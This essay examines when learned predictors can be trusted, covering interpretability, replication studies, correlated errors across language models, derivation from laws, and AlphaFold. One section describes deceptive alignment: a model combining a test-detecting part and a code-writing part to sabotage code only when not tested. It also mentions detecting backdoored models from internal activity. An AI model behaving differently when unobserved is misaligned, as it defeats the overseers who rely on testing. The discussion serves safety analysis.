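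A newer method deals with backups more directly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces that add up to the original. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input, and so that removing any combination of the others leaves the output almost unchanged. During training they searched for the combinations whose removal did the most damage. If two pieces back each other up, removing both does damage, so they cannot both be classed as unnecessary. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that individual heads were the wrong parts to study. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to rewrite by hand some of the computation behind the model's predictions about emotions. Making predictable repairs like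 this is a major purpose of modular testing. But the model had only 67 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-2 XL.

The computing time required is a serious obstacle for bigger models. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of analysis tool for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they consider this infeasible for frontier models. They also warn against reading too much into a search that finds nothing. If investigators examine 30% of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception, the other 70% may still contain one.

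### Parts that are harmful only together

Examining each part of a network separately would not rule out deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other aim. In a 2026 post, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, so checking a model one neuron at a time would reveal nothing about deception, which depends on how the components interact.

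One part of a model might detect whether a test is under way, and another might write code. Both have legitimate uses, and investigators could test each separately and find nothing wrong. Together, the parts could let the model write sabotaged code only when nobody is testing it. Investigators could test combinations of parts, but even 20 parts form more than a million combinations.

The post argues that the pieces must be individually harmless and unable to coordinate. ARC hopes to estimate from a model's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting for the behaviour to appear in a sample of outputs. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling, but this result holds for typical random weights and random inputs. Training gives weights a structure that can make such estimates inaccurate. The researcher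 admits that ARC does not yet fully understand how to correct for this in even one non-trivial example.

Investigators can sometimes find a hidden behaviour without a full list of a network's parts. Barez and colleagues describe backdoored models that behaved deceptively. Standard tests missed the behaviour, but researchers could detect it from the models' internal activity. An alarm from such a detector is useful evidence, but the absence of one does not show that a model is safe.

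### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose these difficulties disappeared and scientists could describe exactly how a network works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even this would not tell them how the phenomenon works that the network predicts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Reliability is a match between the model's predictions and the outcomes in the world.
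2. Faithfulness is a match between an explanation and the model.
3. Neither involves a comparison with the process that produces the outcomes.
4. A model can predict the outcomes correctly by a different process.
5. So a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not, by themselves, justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

One of their examples is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks relied partly on the markers that show which side of the body is which. Explanation methods correctly showed this reliance, but in the same form as reliance on the lungs. Recognizing that the markers had nothing to do with the disease took outside knowledge. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

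Testing at more hospitals exposed that fault. But suppose sick patients lay differently from healthy ones in every population anyone could test. A network that used their posture would then make the same predictions as one that used signs of disease, and nobody could distinguish the two by collecting more data of the same kind. Somebody would have to find or create an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, and would need to know something about the disease to do it.

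Oh and Jin think the gap remains even if a model is right about every possible input. A staircase lamp makes a simple test case. It has a switch at each end and lights when exactly one switch is up. Write 1 for up and 0 for down. These two networks both predict the lamp perfectly:

Model A = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
Model B = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Model A counts the raised switches and subtracts 2 if both are up. Model B has one unit for the case where only x₁ is up and another for the case where only x₂ is up. In the usual wiring, two wires run between the switches, and each completes the circuit in one of these cases, so only Model B resembles the lamp. But both models are perfectly reliable, and these explanations of them are perfectly faithful. Someone with only Model A and its explanation would see equally good scores and have a false idea of the wiring.

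Cutting one of the wires would settle the matter. The lamp would then light in only one of the two cases where it lit before. Deleting a unit from Model B has the same effect, but deleting either unit from Model A does not. However, cutting a wire is an experiment on the lamp, and someone has to know or guess that there are wires to cut, so the example supports Oh and Jin.

But one step in Oh and Jin's reasoning is too strong. They say that credentials cannot justify a true belief if they would be equally good were the belief false. By that standard, a positive result from an accurate medical test would justify nothing, because a false positive looks the same as a true one. Yet the result is good evidence because false positives are rare. Likewise, if independent checks had shown that 90 out of 100 reliable networks in some field worked the same way as the phenomena they predicted, a faithful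 explanation of the next network would be decent evidence about the world. Oh and Jin could accept this, since they allow for outside evidence, which would include such a record. But nobody can assume that the rate is high, because some networks predict orbits well without having learned the force law.

Modellers can also build known causes into a network, so it has to share some of the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin reply that this structure then comes from the modellers' assumptions, not from the network's discovery. The network may still carry out each step in its own way. Oh and Jin do accept explanations of networks as a source of hypotheses about how a phenomenon could work, provided that scientists check them against existing theory or new experiments.

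Part-by-part testing therefore gives people less reason to trust a network than to trust a theory. Removing a circuit tests a claim about the network, whereas the search for Vulcan tested a claim about the sky. Investigators may learn where to repair the network, but they get no separate evidence that the parts that pass are right about the world. To get that evidence, someone would have to say what a part represents and then test that claim outside the network.

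## Independent replication, among laboratories and among models

Scientists can check a result by trying to get it again, without examining its parts. How much a second success supports the result depends on what they changed. The definitions of reproducibility, robustness and replicability below follow the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The term "multiple determination" comes from philosophy.

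- Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same analysis of the same data. A failure suggests a slip in calculation or reporting.
- Robustness means getting a similar result from a different but reasonable analysis of the same data. A failure suggests that the result depended on an analyst's choice.
- Replicability means getting a similar result from new data. A failure suggests that the original sample was a fluke, or that the two studies differed in some way that matters.
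- Multiple determination means reaching the result by another method, with other instruments and assumptions. A failure suggests a fault in one of the methods.

A questionnaire that misleads people in the same way every time could pass every check on this list except a change of method.

### Many routes to one number

At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that molecules existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin answered them by describing 13 ways to find Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. Some used Brownian motion, the jittery movement of tiny grains in a liquid. Others used the blue of the sky, the viscosity of gases or the helium that radium gives off. In his 1913 book, the values ranged from about 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

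*Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* presents the usual reading of Perrin's argument, that 13 independent procedures would hardly have given the same value if there were no molecules to count. Coko reports in *Jean Perrin and the philosophers' stories* that philosophers still disagree about how the argument works.

The coincidence is improbable only if the procedures do not share their errors. A mistake in measuring grains under a microscope would not affect a value calculated from the colour of the sky. But the four procedures based on Brownian motion all needed the size of the grains, and all four gave values between 8% and 15% too high. The other nine ranged from almost exactly right to about 25% too high. Perrin therefore probably had fewer than 13 independent sources, but his argument still holds, because someone who denied that molecules existed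 had no reason to expect the sky and the grains to give values within even a factor of ten of each other.

The astronomers who made the first picture of a black hole, published in 2019, took steps to keep their sources independent. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, observed the centre of the galaxy M87 in 2017. As Doboszewski and Elder explain, the telescopes sample the signal so sparsely that many very different images fit the data. An imaging algorithm has to choose among them by adding assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. Astronomers who expected a ring could have adjusted these assumptions until they saw one.

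To guard against this, the collaboration split its imaging researchers into four teams (*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, 2019). The teams could not discuss their images with each other, or which stations might have poor data. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, an established algorithm that builds an image out of bright points. The other two searched for images that fitted the data and met stated preferences such as smoothness. All four teams found a ring about 40 microarcseconds across.

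*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) points out that their agreement counts for less if the teams had the same biases, and trained astronomers could already see signs of a ring in the calibrated data. Five separate teams later imaged Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, but they already knew from earlier work about problems in the data, according to *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023). In both projects, every team used the same observations, so they were testing robustness, and a fault in the observations could have misled them all. The collaboration dealt with that possibility for M87 by making another image from data it collected in 2018, which showed a ring of about the same size.

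### How often published results replicate

Few results get this much attention. The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, measured how published claims fare when somebody checks them. Its 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

| Check | What researchers did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Repeated the original analyses of 143 papers | 74% matched at least approximately, 54% precisely |
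| Robustness | Had at least five analysts reanalyse the data behind each of 100 papers | 74% of reanalyses led to the original conclusion, and 34% gave nearly the same size of effect |
| Replicability | Tested claims from 164 papers on new data | 49% of papers replicated |

Checking an analysis is usually the easiest of these, but Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, found that data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers they examined. About 91% of results approximately matched the originals when both data and code were available, compared with only 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

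The 49% figure comes from *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which counts a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Counting the 274 claims separately gives 55%. Across 13 measures of success, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples do not explain the failures. But the effects were smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the researchers had selected only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates.

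A failed replication does not prove the original claim false, because the new study may have differed in an important way or missed a real effect. It is also not obvious what a field's replication rate should be. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a rate low without first setting a target. This is reasonable, since a field that tested only safe hypotheses could replicate nearly everything and learn little. But the argument is less helpful to a reader deciding whether to believe a particular paper.

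*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026) reports a similar project in laboratory biology. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative chose 60 experiments that each used one of three common methods: a test of cell activity, a measurement of gene activity or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. It assigned each experiment to three laboratories, which wrote their protocols without seeing the original article. The laboratories completed 143 replications, and a committee that had not seen the results accepted 90 of them as valid, covering 45 experiments. Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

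Laboratories departed from their protocols in 95% of the replications, and their measurements varied more than expected, which made real effects harder to detect. But even among the experiments with enough statistical power, only 26% showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original. The replicating laboratories' results also differed less from one another than from the original results, which suggests that some of the problems were in the published experiments.

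A single unreplicated paper in these fields is therefore weak evidence. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is much stronger because it comes from surveys, chemical analyses and animal experiments, which tend to go wrong in different ways.

### What independence adds

Suppose two judges each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81 ÷ 0.82).

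Now suppose half of each judge's errors come from a shared fault, such as a mistake in a textbook they both studied. The fault makes both of them wrong on 5% of questions. On the remaining 95%, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which brings each judge's total back to 10%:

both wrong = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053
both right = 0.95 × 0.947² ≈ 0.853

When the judges agree, they are now right about 94.2% of the time. Neither has become less accurate, but an answer they agree on is wrong almost five times as often as before.

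A formula from survey statistics extends this to larger groups. Suppose n sources make estimates with equally large errors, and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. The variance of their average is then:

variance of the average = variance of one source × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With m independent sources, the variance would be that of one source divided by m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as informative:

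effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. Adding more helps little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation of errors | 10 sources count as | 100 sources count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
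| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula describes averages, and it can mislead someone who wants to know how often all the sources will fail at once. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs do not determine this rate. Suppose three models each get 10 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and each pair shares 4 errors. If every pair shares the same 4, all three models fail together on those questions, and a majority vote gets only those 4 wrong. If each pair shares a different 4, the models never all fail together, but a majority vote gets 12 questions wrong, which is worse than using one model alone.

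### Replicating a learned predictor

The easiest way to replicate a learned predictor is to train it again with a new random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and the order of its training examples. If the second network gives different answers, the first network's answers depended partly on chance. But the two networks may also agree because they learned the same mistake, since they have the same design and training data.

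Networks can also score equally well on a test and then behave differently in use. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification. Many different rules fit both the training data and the test, and which one a network learns depends on chance. For example, they trained networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Comparing networks trained from different seeds can therefore show, with little effort, that a predictor is unreliable on some new kind of case. This comparison would not have exposed the COVID-19 networks that relied on markers in the X-rays if every seed had led to the same shortcut.

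Changing a network's basic design, or architecture, can reveal errors that came from the old design. Changing the training data can reveal errors that came from the old data, unless the new data contain them too. Hiring a different developer may change everything at once, but two developers that collect text from the same websites do not provide independent bodies of evidence.

They may also share a faulty test. Data leakage occurs when test information gets into the training data, so the score no longer measures performance on new cases. Suppose a model answers 70% of unfamiliar questions correctly, but 20% of the test questions appeared with their answers in its training data, and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. A second company that trained on the same web pages may well report 76% too, and this apparent replication would repeat the same error.

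Leakage is common in science that uses machine learning. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 17 fields in which reviewers had found it, affecting 294 papers. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to beat much older statistical ones, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. One precaution is to test a model on questions written after its training data were collected. Chen included mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025 partly for this reason, but they protect only the tests of older models.

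Checking against a method that does not use a learned predictor is more thorough. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can use opaque networks to make black hole images, but should trust them only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. CLEAN could provide such a check because it does not learn from examples. Where such checks exist, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to explain how the network works. Their condition is reasonable but often hard to meet, because people tend to turn to a learned predictor when other methods are too slow or do not exist.

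### Errors that language models share

Language models often make the same mistakes, so asking several and trusting the answer they agree on is less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on large sets of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

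Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options tempt both people and models more than others. Such options are still a problem for anyone who relies on agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes did not show which one.

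Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their error rates were similar, between 28% and 36%, but the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that this figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

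The formula gives similar results on other tasks. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested models on forecasting the answers to yes-or-no questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on making rough numerical estimates.

| Sources | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of one model, forecasting | 0.68 | 1.4 |
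| 10 different models, forecasting | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 9 different models, comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 30 answers from different small models, estimating | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Kohli estimates that ten people doing the sentence task would count as four to six independent judges, which makes people look much more independent than models. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If most of them made the same mistake, the study counted it as the right answer.

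Chen measured how often every model fails at once, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those 17 right. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3% of problems. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few problems, and Chen's interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

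More accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Kim and colleagues found this after controlling for developer. In simulated trading, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a stronger correlation between two capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. Shared training material is a likely cause. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that identifies shared training text, similar alignment methods, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, as causes.

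Some of this pattern may come from the tests themselves. As models improve, they stop missing easy questions, so their remaining errors are concentrated on the same hard ones. Mistakes in the answer key also make up a larger share of the apparent errors. If a model scores 95% on a test whose key is wrong for 3% of questions, more than half of its apparent errors may be correct answers, and other good models will give the same answers. In the study of rough estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference. Kohli likewise found that the difficulty of the questions explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

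### Choosing models that fail differently

Combining models from different families, an obvious remedy for shared errors, did little in one study to change how often two models accepted the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models that judged whether claims were true, using two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

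The reason is that shared errors depend on the models' error rates as well as on the correlation between them. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂:

both accept = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose both error rates are 15%. Lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 6.8% to 5.6%. Leaving r at 0.36 and lowering both rates to 12% reduces it to 5.2%. A user may therefore gain more from two somewhat more accurate models than from two whose errors are less correlated.

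Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are then consistent.

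Another approach is to choose models that write differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of responses with a file-compression program, since texts with similar structure compress better together than apart. After adjusting for length and character frequency, they found that models with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of tests. Groups of five models chosen for their dissimilar responses gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

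Shared errors can also leave a person judged by several decision-makers no better off than if only one had judged them. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview, since 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, and competent firms judging independently would have rejected many of them too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) analyzes mathematically when a training method can produce several models that seldom all fail on the same person.

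### Whether similar representations are evidence of truth

Some researchers take a much more favourable view of similarity between models. A network converts each input into lists of numbers called representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of increasingly capable models converge because the models are all approximating the same reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues checked whether different models place the same items close together. For example, a vision model might place a photograph of an apple near one of a pear, and a language model might place descriptions of the two fruits near each other.

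The argument resembles Perrin's. Photographs and sentences are very different kinds of data, so if models trained on each arrive at the same arrangement, the most likely explanation seems to be that both kinds of data describe the same world. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence for convergence is already overwhelming, but researchers do not agree on what the models are converging to.

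The convergence researchers find depends partly on how they measure it. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, and comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another makes a high score by chance more likely. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one model's representations, which destroys any real correspondence, and measuring how much similarity still appeared. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models no longer looked much more alike in their overall arrangement of items after the correction. Their representations did increasingly match in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies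 that the correction can remove the overall trend when applied to the best-matching layers, so convergence of the whole arrangement is still an open question.

The similarity may also come from the way people build and train models. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, were more alike than trained ones. The similarity that remained after training was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, so it was poor evidence that their answers were right. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found more similarity among three models of one design than between them and a model of another design. For most of the models it tested, shared statistics in the training data fitted the results better than a universal representation did, though the data could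 not settle the question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the apparent alignment is spurious correlation.

The two explanations are compatible, since text and photographs contain a great deal of accurate information about the world. Someone relying on a model needs to know how likely the models would have been to converge if they were wrong. Suppose models are 90% likely to converge on a feature if it is accurate, and 30% likely if it is not. Someone who thought the feature was 50% likely to be accurate should then raise that estimate to 75% after seeing the models converge. But if most websites repeat the same myth, models trained on them will probably converge on it too. If convergence is 80% likely even when the feature is inaccurate, the estimate should rise only to 53%.

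Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence than agreement between two language models, because false claims in text do not usually change what photographs show. But people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, and many vision models learn from captioned photographs, so the two kinds of model are not fully independent. Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by training models on separate datasets with different known errors and checking whether the models converge on what is true in both. If models agree only about which items are most similar, their agreement could be evidence that one chemical compound resembles another more than it resembles a third, but not that a model has correctly predicted how toxic any of them is.

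## Derivation from known principles

Astronomers are confident that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they can derive its return from the law of gravity and the comet's present orbit. Nobody can check the prediction against observation until then, but the evidence for its premises also supports it, including evidence for the law of gravity that has nothing to do with comets.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

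In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found rules that fitted the recorded positions of the planets. One is that planets move in ellipses, and another is that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Kepler could not explain why the planets followed these rules, but Newton later derived them from his laws of motion and gravity.

The derivation of the second rule is short if the orbit is a circle. Write M for the Sun's mass, r for the distance, T for the period and G for the constant in the law of gravity:

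acceleration that gravity produces = G × M ÷ r²
acceleration that keeps a planet on the circle = 4π² × r ÷ T²

Setting these equal gives:

T² = 4π² ÷ (G × M) × r³

Jupiter's moons also follow a rule of this form, but with a different constant, which can't be calculated from Kepler's fit to the planets. In Newton's version the constant depends on the mass of the central body. An astronomer can therefore calculate Jupiter's mass from the orbit of one moon and then predict the periods of the others.

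Evidence from one domain also bears on another. Near the ground, objects fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so gravity there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The second formula gives the same figure from the Moon's distance (384,000 km) and period (27.3 days). A falling stone is therefore evidence about the Moon and, through the same law, about comets. IAI's *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* lists the path of a thrown ball and the rhythm of the tides among the other consequences of Newton's few equations.

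Probability theory makes the inheritance exact. If a prediction follows from several premises, then:

probability of the prediction ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about the premises)

If a prediction follows from three premises with probabilities of 99%, 99% and 98%, its probability is at least 96%. This lower limit comes from the same theorem as Boge's upper limit on the credibility of broad hypotheses. A prediction from a fitted curve has no such lower limit unless someone can support the premise that the pattern will continue.

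Halley's comet shows how a derivation can give a more precise prediction than a pattern alone. Since 1531, the time between its returns has varied from about 74.4 to 76.7 years. From this record alone, someone could count forward from its last return, in February 1986, and expect the comet between mid-2060 and late 2062. Astronomers who calculate the pull of the planets expect it to pass closest to the Sun in late July 2061. They also know what could throw off their calculation, such as the jets of gas that push the heated comet slightly off course, and they include an estimate of that push.

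However, scientists sometimes discover a law without knowing its limits. Newton could not have known that his equations become inaccurate at very high speeds. Physicists learned this from relativity, which also lets them calculate the error. For a planet moving as fast as the Earth, the error is on the order of one part in 100 million.

### When a premise fails

A valid derivation from a false premise can lead to a false prediction, as Le Verrier's search for Vulcan showed. Computer scientists learned this on a larger scale in October 2026, when the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) turned out to be false.

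The hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT. Given a formula such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)", the task is to decide whether the variables can be made true or false so that every bracket contains at least one true item. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, so each extra variable doubles the work. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the work grows exponentially for any method, meaning there is some number c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(c × n) steps.

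Researchers used ETH as a premise for many other results. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm for finding k people who all know one another in a network of n could do essentially better than checking every group, which takes roughly nᵏ steps. Lance Fortnow describes the refutation of ETH in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic followed with its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

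The derivations from ETH are still valid, and Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true, but those conclusions have lost the support ETH gave them. Suppose someone thought ETH was 90% likely to be true, and that a result derived from it had a 50% chance of being true even if ETH were false. They would have given the result a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% before the refutation, and 50% after it. Every result that depended on ETH alone suffered a similar loss on the same day, because derivations from one premise are no more independent than networks trained on data with the same error.

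The evidence for hypotheses of this kind was mostly that people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm. Bill Gasarch gave that reason two years earlier for a related conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. He added, "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting," in a draft he later posted in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). That conjecture was also false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) reduced the number of steps from n² to n^1.9992, which would save about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors.

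These premises may have been false in a way that matters little to programmers. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. People can still believe that large puzzles are slow to solve with existing methods, but anyone who took ETH as a proof that no faster method existed was wrong.

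### The AlphaFold trilemma

Biologists have no general law from which they could derive a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up in water, and the sequence is thought to determine the shape, but the principle is unknown. AlphaFold predicts the shapes anyway, with high measured accuracy. The philosopher Daria Zakharova (2024) argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that this forces a choice, because three plausible claims cannot all be true:

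1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it is derivable from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Most of AlphaFold's predictions are untested. Under the second claim, untested predictions are knowledge only if they come from a known principle. The only principle they could come from is one hidden inside AlphaFold, and the third claim rules that out.

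Zakharova supports the first claim with examples from scientific practice. Drug researchers take structures from AlphaFold's database and design molecules to fit them, usually without testing the structures first. Scientists have also counted some predictions, such as Dirac's prediction of antiparticles, as discoveries before anyone confirmed them. Zakharova argues that if scientists use AlphaFold's predicted structures just as they use measured ones, it makes no difference whether a critic calls the predictions good hypotheses.

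The case for the second claim rests on examples like Halley's comet. Zakharova holds that scientists knew of black holes for decades before the first picture of one in 2019, because their existence followed from general relativity. The premises can also be more modest, as when a chemist who knows the relevant properties of a new salt states the shape of its crystals before they form. By contrast, Zakharova finds it absurd to call a guru's predictions of future Nobel-worthy discoveries knowledge, even if the guru has a good record, since we would then owe the guru a Nobel Prize. This example is weaker than it looks, because the prize is for making discoveries, and someone can know a fact without having discovered it.

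The third claim is intuitively plausible. If a black box full of information fell from the sky and nobody could open it, its contents would hardly count as part of human science.

Zakharova still rejects the third claim. She draws on Alexander Bird, who treats scientific knowledge as belonging to science as a social enterprise, so that something can be known to science even if no individual has it in mind, such as a result in a library book. Bird sets three conditions for such knowledge. It must be possible to state it as a proposition, there must be mechanisms that favour truth over error, and it must feed into further research or action. Zakharova thinks AlphaFold's hidden principle can meet all three, because AlphaFold was trained on the accumulated data of biology, other scientists check and correct its output, and its predictions guide decisions about drugs.

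Bird thinks knowledge serves its social function mainly through people's access to it, so Zakharova goes further than he does. The first condition is also a difficulty for her, because a predicted structure is easy to state as a proposition, but nobody can state the hidden principle or has shown that there is one. She assumes that it exists for the sake of argument and leaves open whether AlphaFold relies on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold.

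### Lotteries, thermometers and comets

Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's reliability cannot replace the hidden principle as the known generalisation behind each prediction, because knowing how often AlphaFold is right does not amount to knowing that it is right about a particular protein. Similarly, someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets knows the odds, but does not know on that basis that the ticket will lose.

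But predictions from theory are also only probable. Halley's comet could break up before 2061, as other comets have. If the chance of that were just one in 10,000, the comet's return would be less certain than the ticket's losing. Zakharova counts the return as knowledge, so a small chance of error cannot disqualify AlphaFold.

Errors accumulate in both theories and learned predictors, so this alone does not justify trusting theories more. In a lottery, each ticket holder will almost certainly lose, but they cannot all know that they will lose, because somebody wins. Likewise, if AlphaFold were right 99% of the time, about 2 million of its 200 million structures would be wrong. And if 1,000 predictions derived from a theory each have a 99.9% probability of being true and their errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are true.

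AlphaFold also differs from the lottery case because it calculates a different structure for each sequence, while the belief that a ticket will lose is the same for every ticket, including the winner. AlphaFold is therefore more like a thermometer. People could learn the temperature from thermometers before they had a correct theory of heat, even though thermometers are sometimes faulty. A test that labelled every compound harmless because most compounds are would be a closer match to the lottery.

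Derivation still has the advantage of dividing doubt about a prediction into parts. An astronomer who is unsure about the predicted return of Halley's Comet in 2061 can separately check the measured orbit, the effect of gas jets and the risk of a breakup. A biologist who is unsure about a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold has its general error rate and confidence score, but may not know whether AlphaFold tends to fail on that kind of protein. This is a good reason to prefer a derived prediction when one is available, but it does not show that a prediction without a derivation can never be knowledge.

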